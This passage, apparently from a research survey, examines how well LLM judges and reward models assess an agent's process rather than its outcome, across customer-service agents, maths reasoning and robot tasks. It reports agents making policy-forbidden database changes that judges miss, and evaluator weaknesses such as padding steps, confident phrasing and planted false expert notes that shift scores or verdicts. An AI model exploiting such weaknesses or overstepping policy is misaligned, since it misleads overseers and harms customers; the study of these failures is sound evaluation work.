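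Two people then labelled 120 of these runs. In 11 of them, the agent changed the database when the policy required it to refuse, for instance by cancelling a reservation that the customer was not entitled to cancel. These faults change the final state, so a database check catches them, but the conversation can still end politely, with the customer satisfied. Im gave the full transcripts to three models, each with and without the policy.

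| Judge | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 11 | 40 |

Recall is misleading here too, because giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it much stricter but hardly any better at telling runs with a forbidden change from correct ones. Without the policy, it rejected 45% of the runs with a forbidden change and 20% of the correct ones, a difference of 25 points. With the policy, it rejected 100% and 73%, a difference of 27 points.

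However, the human labels may exaggerate this strictness. The two annotators disagreed so often about policy compliance that they decided to count a run as compliant if its final state was, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way. A judge that penalised such a mistake would fail a run that the annotators had called fully correct. Since Cao and colleagues found violations in at least a quarter of successful runs, some of those 40 verdicts may have been right, but checking would require reading the runs.

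Im also tested a simple program that compares whether a task called for a database change with whether one happened. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only 2 of the correct runs. But Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task did not call for one, so the program was bound to catch them all. The program also needs an answer key showing whether each task calls for a change, and it cannot detect a change with the wrong content.

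### Missing evidence and cheap judges

A more capable model is a poor substitute for the missing evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on generated text, where the evidence is the source material the text should agree with. In one example, an assistant said it could not determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. The same judge flagged the answer when it also saw the passages the assistant had retrieved, one of which gave a price range.

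Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of factual claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of correct items passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it.

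Feedback from a judge that has not seen the evidence can also do harm. In a test of instruction following, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers after feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements the model met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling it to revise raised the share to 87%. An agent that learns from a judge that sees only its replies could get worse in the same way, though the researchers did not test agents' runs.

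### Judging each step of a computer task

Some newer benchmarks, such as AgentProcessBench and OSWorld-Pro, focus on the quality of individual steps. For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues collected 67,264 human labels on agents using desktop software. The 305 tasks have about nine subgoals each, and the agent must complete each subgoal before starting the next. A judge received every screenshot from a run, often hundreds, and answered four questions about each step. The table gives macro-F1 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, with a maximum of 100.

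| Question about the step | People | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Does it make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Is the subgoal possible at all? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The judge was almost as good as people at recognising a finished subgoal, which is often visible on the screen. It was much worse at recognising whether a step had helped. Wang and colleagues suspect that the questions it did worse on are partly subjective. For example, an edit to a program might add both a useful function and a bug. But people agreed with each other far more than they agreed with the judge, so subjectivity can explain only part of the gap.

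More reasoning didn't help with every question. It made GPT-5.6 Sol judge too many subgoals possible. People marked subgoals as impossible in 15% of cases, while the model did so in 10% with no reasoning and 5% at the highest reasoning setting.

### Failures by stronger agents

Judges may also accept more failures as agents improve. AgentRewardBench contains runs by web agents, with experts' verdicts on whether each succeeded. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reanalysed 1,106 of these runs by four agents, along with the verdicts of 14 LLM judges and one rule-based evaluator. Some judges saw screenshots and others saw a text description of the web page.

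On the same tasks, the evaluators accepted failed runs by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 percentage points more often on average than failed runs by the other agents. They accepted failed runs by the weakest, Llama 3.3, about 7 points less often. One GPT-4o judge accepted between 5% and 18% of failed runs, depending on the agent. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed 89% of the time.

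Four agents are too few to establish a trend, so Li tested the idea on 35 coding agents. Three judges saw a software problem and the agent's proposed fix, but not how the agent arrived at it. For a typical agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted 66% of the fixes that failed the project's tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed fixes more often from agents that solved more problems (average rank correlation 0.82). Both experiments measured whether judges can recognise a failed result, so they don't show whether judges notice a bad process behind a good one. They suggest that a judge's error rate measured on one agent may underestimate its error rate on that agent's successor.

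### Keeping the process and changing the result

The opposite test keeps the agent's steps the same and changes the result. It checks for *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. If the payment service loses the kettle refund, a judge asked whether the agent followed the policy should give the same verdict as before, but a judge asked whether the customer got the money should change its verdict. The test must therefore make clear which question the judge is answering.

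Mohammadi's results include a close version of this test. Skipping the eligibility check was the only planted fault that occurred with both good and bad outcomes. In 25 runs the customer still received the right amount, and in the other 25 the agent paid too much because it ignored a restocking fee. When the judge could see all the steps, it flagged all 50 runs under either instruction, so it was no more lenient when the amount was right. But the comparison could not reveal a bias when every run was flagged, and the overpaid runs also contained a second fault that the judge could see.

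An agent's own report of success might also sway a judge. Li tested this by showing judges the same proposed fix with or without the agent's final message, chosen at random. Across 21 coding agents and 100 tasks, Li found no evidence that the message made any of the three judges accept more failed fixes. This result may not apply to customer service, where Li cites work by Advani on judges misled by confident closing messages.

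Showing a judge the right answer can lead it to make less use of other evidence. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct reference summary next to the source article, judges lost 82% of the precision they had gained from the article, perhaps because they treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help with questions that had a single right answer. A judge given both the correct final database and the agent's steps could also rely on the database and neglect the steps, but that would need to be tested separately.

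### A false note from an expert

Somebody else's conclusion can also change a judge's verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that saw the agent's full trajectory and could run code, query the database or search the web, depending on the task. The tasks covered databases, files, web research, terminal commands and software repairs.

Brown and colleagues had each judge assess a run three times and took the majority verdict. They then added a note saying a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict, and the judge assessed it three more times. The *harmful flip rate* is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong with the note. It was above zero for every judge on every dataset and reached 40% in the worst case. A few verdicts might have flipped on a rerun without the note, but that is unlikely to explain rates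 this high.

In one run, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the expert's note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it found the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the run because the expert had said so.

Brown and colleagues used three other models to classify the harmful flips. For the two Claude judges, in 67% to 75% of these flips the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. These shares are approximate because one of the classifying models was also one of the judges being tested.

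A note stating that a fault was present had more effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than one telling it to check for a fault, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". An expert's opinion had more effect than another LLM judge's. On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success, so a careless earlier reviewer could cause a filter to discard good runs.

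The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they investigated for longer, though the correlations were weak (about 0.2). The extra investigation may not have caused the changes, since a judge may keep investigating because its findings contradict the note. For the open-weight judges, the correlation was negative.

A warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful flip rate from 18% to 5%, but it also cut how often a correct note fixed a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. About a third of those corrections came from better investigation, so a blanket warning also does some harm. The experiment varied the earlier verdict on the result, not the result itself, so it does not test outcome bias. Unlike the false note, a real result can also be evidence about what the agent did.

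### When a judge fails a correct run

A judge that reads every step has more chances to flag something harmless. Mohammadi's larger step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but those runs all followed the same script. Among the real agent's runs, it flagged 4 that the automatic checks passed. All 4 contained a repeated tool call, which wastes a little time but breaks none of the checker's rules. Cao and colleagues found that some of their judge's false alarms came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" where the policy said "non-refundable".

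When a judge and a benchmark disagree, it isn't always clear which is wrong. On τ-bench, one of Li's judges reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's reward does not measure. The judge had the company's policy, so it may have detected a real violation that left no trace in the database, or it may have penalised a harmless habit, and comparing its scores with the reward can't settle which.

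A judge may also reject a valid step because part of the record is missing. Im required a GPT-4.1 mini verifier to approve each database change before it took effect. To save space, Im gave the verifier only recent messages and cut each one off after 800 characters. In one run, the verifier rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly citing a lack of confirmation that the order was still pending. That confirmation appeared 950 characters into a tool's response.

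## Do reward models for written reasoning depend on the reasoning?

A language model usually writes out its steps before answering a mathematics problem. A program can check the answer against a key, but this check doesn't show whether the steps support the answer. An *outcome reward model* learns from such checks to predict whether a whole solution has the right answer. A process reward model scores each step, so it should give a wrong step a low score even when the final answer is right.

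In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared rewarding only the final answer with rewarding the reasoning steps on grade-school math problems. Both produced about as many right answers, but sound steps required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues found that a process reward model picked out right solutions to harder problems better than an outcome reward model did. They also released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on solution steps.

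### How the final answer gets into step labels

Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them by having a language model complete a solution several times from a given step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and a "hard" label is 1 if at least one does. If three of the eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

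These labels measure the chance of success from that point, so they can be wrong about whether the step itself is correct. If a solution contains "7 × 8 = 54" and one of the eight continuations corrects the slip, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1. A correct step in a very difficult problem gets 0 if all eight continuations fail.

At the last step there is nothing left to continue, so the label depends only on whether the final answer is right. If a solution reached the right answer despite an earlier wrong step, at least one of eight continuations from that step will probably reach it too. This method is therefore especially likely to mislabel wrong steps that precede right answers.

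Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources. They measured how well it found the first wrong step, using an F1 score that combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. They also had it choose the best of eight solutions to each problem.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Finding errors (F1) | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
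| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors and the worst at choosing solutions, though only by a point. Choosing the best of eight counts only right answers, so it gives no credit for rejecting a right answer with faulty steps. A developer who used only this test might have preferred the continuation labels. (None of the three models beat simply taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.)

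Newer methods try to fix the labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) prompts a language model to judge whether later steps had to correct the current one. Human labels still seem valuable, since *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a model trained on automatically generated labels scored very low at finding errors.

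### Removing the question or the steps

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) edited questions and solutions to find out which parts of the input affect a reward model's score. They tested four models: two Skywork process reward models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an outcome model and a process model both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For the process models, they used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution.

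They measured how much each edit changed the smaller Skywork model's score, using 32 solutions per question. Among the edits that removed something, removing the question changed scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Removing the last half of the steps often changed scores more than removing the first half. Among the edits to the question, changing its numbers had the largest effect, and pairing a solution with a different question had a moderate effect.

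They also used each reward model to choose among several solutions after the edits. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks, with 16 solutions per problem for the Skywork models and eight for the Llama models.

| What the reward model received | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome | Llama process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no choice) | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
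| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4% | 64.7% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| Question, first half of steps removed | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question, last half of steps removed | 64.6% | 64.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the question matters little. The Skywork results fit this conclusion fairly well, although choosing among solutions gained only two or three points even before anything was removed. The Llama results don't fit it, because removing the question reduced the outcome model's 10.4-point gain by 3 points, as much as removing the first half of the steps did.

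Removing the question can have little effect even on a model that uses the question when it has one, because solutions often repeat the facts they need and a model can check arithmetic without knowing what the problem was. Both Llama models do use the question, since replacing it with a different one eliminated their entire gain.

The edits that changed the question also made the solution wrong. A solution that correctly calculates the price of three notebooks is wrong if the question now asks about five, so an accurate evaluator should lower its score. Xu and colleagues reported only the size of the score changes, not their direction, so we can't tell whether the scores fell.

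Removing steps has other problems. Removing the last half of a solution also removes the final answer, so a change in score could come from losing the steps or losing the answer. Removing the first half keeps the answer, but the remaining steps then rely on results that no longer appear. Removing every step leaves a bare answer, which looks unlike the solutions these models learned from. The large effect of removing every step does show that the answer alone doesn't determine the score. But testing whether a reward model can detect bad reasoning requires putting a wrong step before a right answer, and none of the edits does this.

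### Right answers with wrong steps

Language models produce many such solutions without any editing. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions by 12 language models. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing an error was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 19% for the competition problems in the MATH dataset, and 52% for the Olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH.

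An evaluator gets credit for a faulty solution only if it identifies the first wrong step exactly. Zhang and colleagues report how often evaluators do this for all faulty solutions and for those with correct final answers. Combining these rates with the number of solutions of each kind gives the rate for faulty solutions with wrong final answers.

| Process reward model | MATH, right answer | MATH, wrong answer | Omni-MATH, right answer | Omni-MATH, wrong answer |
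|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, continuation labels | 10% | 21% | 1% | 5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27% | 47% | 13% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human labels | 50% | 48% | 28% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68% | 68% | 56% | 55% |

On MATH, the model trained on continuation labels from Math-Shepherd, an earlier public dataset, found errors half as often when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. The model trained on human labels did not show the same drop, as it should have if errors before right answers were harder to spot. The final answer therefore probably leaked into the scores through the continuation labels.

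Zhang and colleagues released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which also learned from continuation labels, but only on solutions where an LLM judge agreed with the labels about where the error was. On MATH and Omni-MATH, it found errors equally well in solutions with right and wrong final answers. A gap remained on OlympiadBench, another set of hard problems, where it found 48% of errors in solutions with right answers and 58% in those with wrong ones.

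A model that scores individual steps is not necessarily good at judging them. Zhang and colleagues also applied a large outcome reward model to each partial solution, and it was better at finding errors than seven of the nine process reward models that were not their own final releases.

### Leniency towards wrong steps

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later benchmarks have made the errors harder to find. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains that in PRMBench, language models insert errors of particular types into solutions and people check the results. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses recent, mostly open-ended Olympiad problems, so an evaluator often has no final answer to rely on. It also counts every step derived from a mistake as wrong, whereas ProcessBench considers only the first error.

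*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares how often evaluators recognise correct and wrong steps on PRMBench. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process reward model accepted 95% of the correct steps but caught only 31% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 83% and caught 58%. GenPRM-7B caught 74% of the wrong steps but rejected almost half of the correct ones.

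Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to the training data. People marked 73% of the steps in PRM800K as correct, but only 14% of the full solutions were correct, because a solution with one wrong step usually has many correct ones. A model trained on these labels can therefore do fairly well by leaning towards "correct".

Leniency limits what can be gained by choosing among more solutions. Suppose an evaluator accepts every sound solution and a share α of unsound ones, and a developer picks one of the accepted solutions at random. If a share p of all solutions is sound, then with enough solutions the chance of picking a sound one approaches

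p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.69, this limit is 59%, however many solutions the developer generates. An evaluator that rejects some sound solutions but accepts no unsound ones has no such limit, because it will eventually accept a sound one.

Models still often reach right answers through unsound solutions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, on science benchmarks. Between 8% and 44% of the answers credited as correct came from invalid shortcuts, such as guessing or trying possible answers without a derivation.

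### Changing a step or changing the answer

Natural errors vary in difficulty, so comparing them can't cleanly separate the effect of a wrong step from that of a wrong answer. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) introduced the two kinds of error separately in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, an audit of CoT-Pass@k, a metric that counts a right answer only if an LLM judge also approves the reasoning. They took 720 solutions with right answers to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four edited copies of each. The table shows how many solutions each judge approved by majority vote over three attempts.

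| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle, right answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of reasoning removed, right answer | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning made no clear difference to any judge, so their paired discrimination was about zero. Changing only the final answer lowered approval by 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6. R1-distill, the judge chosen for the metric, still approved 71% of these wrong answers.

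When only the final answer is changed, it contradicts the reasoning before it, so a judge can reject the solution without checking any mathematics. In the last row, the same wrong number appears throughout the solution, which removes this contradiction. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 then approved more solutions, even though more of the reasoning was wrong. These two judges seem to give more weight to whether the reasoning agrees with the answer than to whether the steps are right. R1-distill didn't follow this pattern.

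Some of the changed numbers may have been harmless. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether later steps used each changed number, and a judge could reasonably treat an isolated wrong digit as a typo. The judges also respond to more than the answer. Qwen3.6 approved only 62% of the solutions with correct answers from older Qwen2.5 models, compared with 95% of those from newer models. Something in how the older models wrote or reasoned must have affected its judgments, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

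### Padding and rearranging correct solutions

An evaluator that depends on the reasoning should also give the same score after an edit that leaves the reasoning sound. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three kinds of edit to 4,687 solutions: inserting steps that only restate or verify earlier ones, rearranging steps that don't depend on one another, and adding phrases such as "clearly". It compared the scores of five process reward models before and after the edits.

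The table shows how strongly scores correlated with correct answers, how much of that correlation disappeared after each edit, and how many solutions gained more than 10% in score.

| Process reward model | Original correlation | Lost after padding | Lost after reordering | Scores raised by padding | Scores raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22% | 33% |
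| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 48% | 22% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 12% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 39% | 15% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 2% | 1% |

RLHFlow looks robust only because its scores already had little relation to correctness. Confident phrases had much less effect. They lowered the correlation by at most 0.020 for any model, although they raised 14% of Qwen's scores by more than 10%.

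Padding can raise a score through simple arithmetic if the evaluator averages its step scores. Adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the average by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old steps).

If a solution's score is the mean of its step scores, adding two restatements that each get 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the score from 0.6 to 0.7. The restatements may well be true, so an evaluator can score every step correctly and still reward padding. Using the lowest step score instead would prevent this, as long as the new steps don't change the scores of the old ones.

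The reordering results are harder to interpret. People checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and found that 11% of the reorderings had damaged the reasoning. Shihab and colleagues removed these, but others probably remain among the unchecked solutions, and those would deserve lower scores. The researchers also labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, so a weaker correlation means that the scores are worse at predicting whether the answer is right, which isn't quite the same as being worse at judging the steps.

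### Why shuffling shows less in text than in video

A written step often includes its inputs and its result, whereas a video frame usually doesn't show which frame came before it. A reader who finds "$12 + $2 = $14" can look for the lines that produced the $12 and the $2, wherever they are. If shuffling the steps doesn't change an evaluator's score, the evaluator may have ignored their order or worked out how the steps depend on each other.

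In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that models can extract answers from shuffled reasoning. They scrambled the lines of three models' own reasoning and had each model answer immediately. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy barely changed. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 91.3% with the lines in order and 90.9% with them scrambled. On programming problems, accuracy fell 2 to 10 points, perhaps because the order of lines in a program matters.

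This experiment tested whether models could find an answer rather than judge the steps. The reasoning often stated the answer, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to zero when Chen and colleagues masked every digit. A model might therefore have copied the answer without using the rest of the reasoning.

Order can have a larger effect on some reasoning. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) scrambled the steps of a model's reasoning and measured how much less probable its answer became. They then trained the small model Gemma-3-4B with an extra reward for right answers whose probability fell the most. It solved 46.8% of problems on five unseen kinds of puzzle, compared with 41.8% when only right answers were rewarded. But as with shuffled video, part of the fall in probability could be because the scrambled input is unfamiliar to the model.

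In an invented example, a customer buys three notebooks at $4 each and two pens at $1 each, pays with a $20 note and wants to know the change.

- **A:** The notebooks cost 3 × $4 = $12.
- **B:** The pens cost 2 × $1 = $2.
- **C:** Together they cost $12 + $2 = $14.
- **D:** The change is $20 − $14 = $6.

The order B, A, C, D is harmless because neither A nor B uses the other's result. The order A, C, B, D breaks a dependency because C uses the cost of the pens before B has calculated it. Three simple evaluators would respond differently.

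| Evaluator | B, A, C, D | A, C, B, D |
|---|---|---|
| Checks each line by itself | Same score | Same score |
| Expects the usual order | Lower score | Lower score |
| Checks what each step depends on | Same score | Lower score |

A full shuffle would mix the two kinds of reordering, so a change in score could not distinguish the last two evaluators. Even with separate reorderings, the right response to the order A, C, B, D depends on the instruction. C is unsupported at that point, so an evaluator asked whether each step follows from the previous ones should mark it down. But all four lines are true and together justify the answer, so an evaluator asked whether the solution contains a valid calculation should accept it. Rearranging a calculation changes only its presentation, unlike issuing a refund before checking eligibility, where the order of the actions matters.

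Changing an intermediate result is a more direct test than changing the order. If B read "2 × $1 = $3" and the other lines stayed the same, the final answer would still be $6, but an evaluator that depends on the reasoning should give B a lower score.

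## Can an evaluator be made to judge the process?

A reward model trained on successful demonstrations can learn to raise its score as time passes. Many of the robot reward models described so far were trained in ways meant to prevent this. Such training may make an evaluator judge the task better, or it may only replace one surface cue with another. In video recognition, debiasing methods such as StillMix did best on the tests that most resembled their own training, so a gain on a test that resembles the training is weak evidence of better judgment. *Ablations*, in which developers retrain a model without one ingredient and measure what changes, are more informative.

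### Taking away the clock

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a small reward model on demonstrations of 20 simulated tasks and on recordings from a large public robot dataset. Each frame's label was the fraction of the video that had passed, so the model could have got every label right by counting frames. They made two changes to prevent this shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues put a position code on only the first frame, because codes on every frame would have revealed the answer. The model can then tell where the video starts, which helps it distinguish pushing from pulling, but it can't read the time of later frames from a code.

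They also trained the model on *rewound* videos. Suppose a demonstration has ten frames. A rewound version might play frames 1 to 6, then go back through frames 5, 4 and 3, so a robot that had grasped a cup seems to let go of it. The labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6, then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A model that counted frames would output 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the last three.

The table gives rank correlations for 17 tasks that were not in the training data. The first column compares scores with elapsed time in successful demonstrations, and the second measures how well average scores put failed, nearly successful and successful runs in the right order.

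| Version | Agreement with time | Ranking of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Position codes on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| No rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| No reworded instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Adding position codes to every frame made the scores agree better with time but rank the runs less accurately. A developer who compared the two designs by value-order correlation would therefore have picked the one that ranks runs worse. Leaving out rewinding hurt the ranking more than the position codes did. But leaving out the reworded instructions (such as "shut the door" for "close the door") hurt it almost as much as leaving out rewinding, although rewording has nothing to do with time. Part of the benefit of rewinding may therefore come from more varied training data. The ranking test used only six runs per task, so small differences mean little.

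Training on rewound video does not teach a model to judge the process, because a frame gets the same label whichever way the video plays. Frame 4, for example, gets 0.4 in both directions. A model could therefore fit these labels perfectly by looking only at the current frame. That is better than scoring by elapsed time, but it is still a judgment of the current state. Real setbacks also look different from rewound ones. Liang and colleagues point out that a dropped object falls, whereas a rewound grasp shows a robot neatly putting the object back.

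Generative Value Learning shuffles video frames so that a model can't rely on time to judge progress. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared shuffled and ordered frames in three general models, with almost the same prompts, on 3,515 robot videos. It measured average precision for setbacks, which is high if the largest predicted drops in progress are real drops. The models scored between 9% and 11% with shuffled frames, which is probably close to guessing, and between 16% and 22% with ordered frames. Shuffling stopped the models from relying on time, but it also removed information they needed to recognise a setback.

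### Wrong instructions and shortened videos

Lee and colleagues turned successful demonstrations into two kinds of failure for RoboReward. They paired some videos with a different instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might come with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf or to clean the pot. They also ended some videos early while keeping the original instruction. Language models wrote the new instructions and discarded examples whose grade, from 1 to 5, did not fit the video.

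The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average error in grades. The real runs come from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots controlled by learned policies.

| Training | Whole benchmark | Real runs only |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| None (the original Qwen3-VL model) | 1.03 | 0.93 |

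Training on the artificial failures greatly reduced errors on the whole benchmark, but Lee and colleagues had made much of that benchmark with the same two edits. The artificial failures made no difference on real runs. All three trained versions had also learned from other RoboArena runs, however, so this doesn't prove that the artificial failures are useless for real ones. They may help on robots for which nobody has recorded failures, but that would need a separate test.

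Training without artificial failures made the model worse than the original on the full benchmark. Without them, every training video from outside RoboArena showed a success, so the model may have learned to give high grades to anything that looked like a demonstration.

The changed instructions were meant to make the model pay attention to what the robot was told to do, but RoboValue's object tests showed that they did not make it check the object reliably. A model can reject "clean the pot" without checking which vegetable went into it. Shortened videos may also introduce a new cue, because they often stop while the arm is still moving or holding something. A model could then learn that a run is complete once the arm has withdrawn.

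These labels grade only the final state, so even perfect training on them would produce an evaluator that judges only the endpoint. Such an evaluator can still be enough to teach a robot a simple task. On a real robot arm, training with RoboReward-8B raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With a person's verdicts as the reward, success reached 75% for the toy and 90% for the drawer. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

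### Comparing whole runs

Elapsed time is a poor label for a failed run, and scoring every frame by hand is laborious. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues avoided the problem by also training Robometer to pick which of two runs better carried out an instruction. Some pairs contained a success and a failure at the same task, some contained a run of the right task and a run of a different task, and some contained a normal video and a rewound one. Every clip had eight frames, so the model could not use length to pick the better run.

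They tested the effect of each addition on robots and scenes from outside the training data.

| Training | VOC | Final ranking (τ) | Average score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed runs added as well | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC hardly changed, while the ranking became twice as good. Comparisons helped even before the failed runs were added, when the worse video in each pair was either rewound or from another task. Adding the failed runs helped further, though it also made the training set larger. In a separate simulated experiment, τ rose from 0.63 to 0.74 and then to 0.92.

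A strong starting model was essential. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues replaced the pretrained vision-language model with a larger version of ReWiND's network and kept the same training objectives, τ was 0.01.

These gains are in ranking final scores, so they show that Robometer got better at judging results but don't show that it follows the process. In later failures, it gave robots almost as much credit for opening the wrong drawer as for opening the right one, which suggests that it still relied on whether any drawer had opened. If most failed runs in training show a robot that opened nothing, a model can choose the better run from that cue alone. Only failed runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer would force it to check which one opened.

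### Labelling failures and recoveries

Zhai and colleagues developed VLAC-Cut to choose which parts of a run another robot policy should learn from. A policy that copies a whole run, including a dropped cup and the recovery, may learn to drop cups too. VLAC-Cut divides the run into parts that advance the task, waste time, cause a failure or recover from one. Training then uses only the parts that advance the task or recover from a failure.

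To train and test it, Zhai and colleagues relabelled 28,167 videos with progress scores at about 375,000 moments. The score can fall, and it goes below zero if the robot leaves things worse than they were at the start. They added their own recordings of dropped objects, wrong objects and repeated grasp attempts. They also made artificial setbacks from pairs of labelled moments, to discourage the model from assuming that later frames always show more progress.

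VLAC-Cut's average precision for setbacks was 39.5% on the paper's held-out videos, compared with 22.0% for the next best evaluator. The advantage is large, but the other evaluators were not trained on this labelling scheme. VLAC-Cut also differs from them in size and training sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on real failures.

RRM-Bench-1K is a more independent test. Its suites on broken constraints and motion without effect contain 34 failed runs. The last column below shows the share of these runs whose final score at least matched that of a typical completed run of the same task.

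| Evaluator | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real | Failed runs scored like successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC-8B | 29% | 12% | 72% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 27% | 28% | 50% |
| Robometer-4B | 26% | 18% | 9% |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 47% | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (sequence) | 24% | 74% | 6% |

VLAC-Cut was more reliable than the earlier VLAC-8B when it reported a fall, but it did not detect more of them.

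VLAC-Cut had the highest falling F1 of any single-view evaluator on the broken-constraint suite, at 0.229, but it could still score half of the failed runs like successes because the test for falls counts only the direction of a change. If the score dips from 0.80 to 0.79 when a robot uses the wrong basket, that counts as detecting the fall, and the run can still finish with as much credit as a success. The evaluator's design may also contribute to these high scores, since Zhai and colleagues intended the score to reflect how the run is likely to continue as well as its current state. The score is therefore a poor substitute for a verdict on a finished task.

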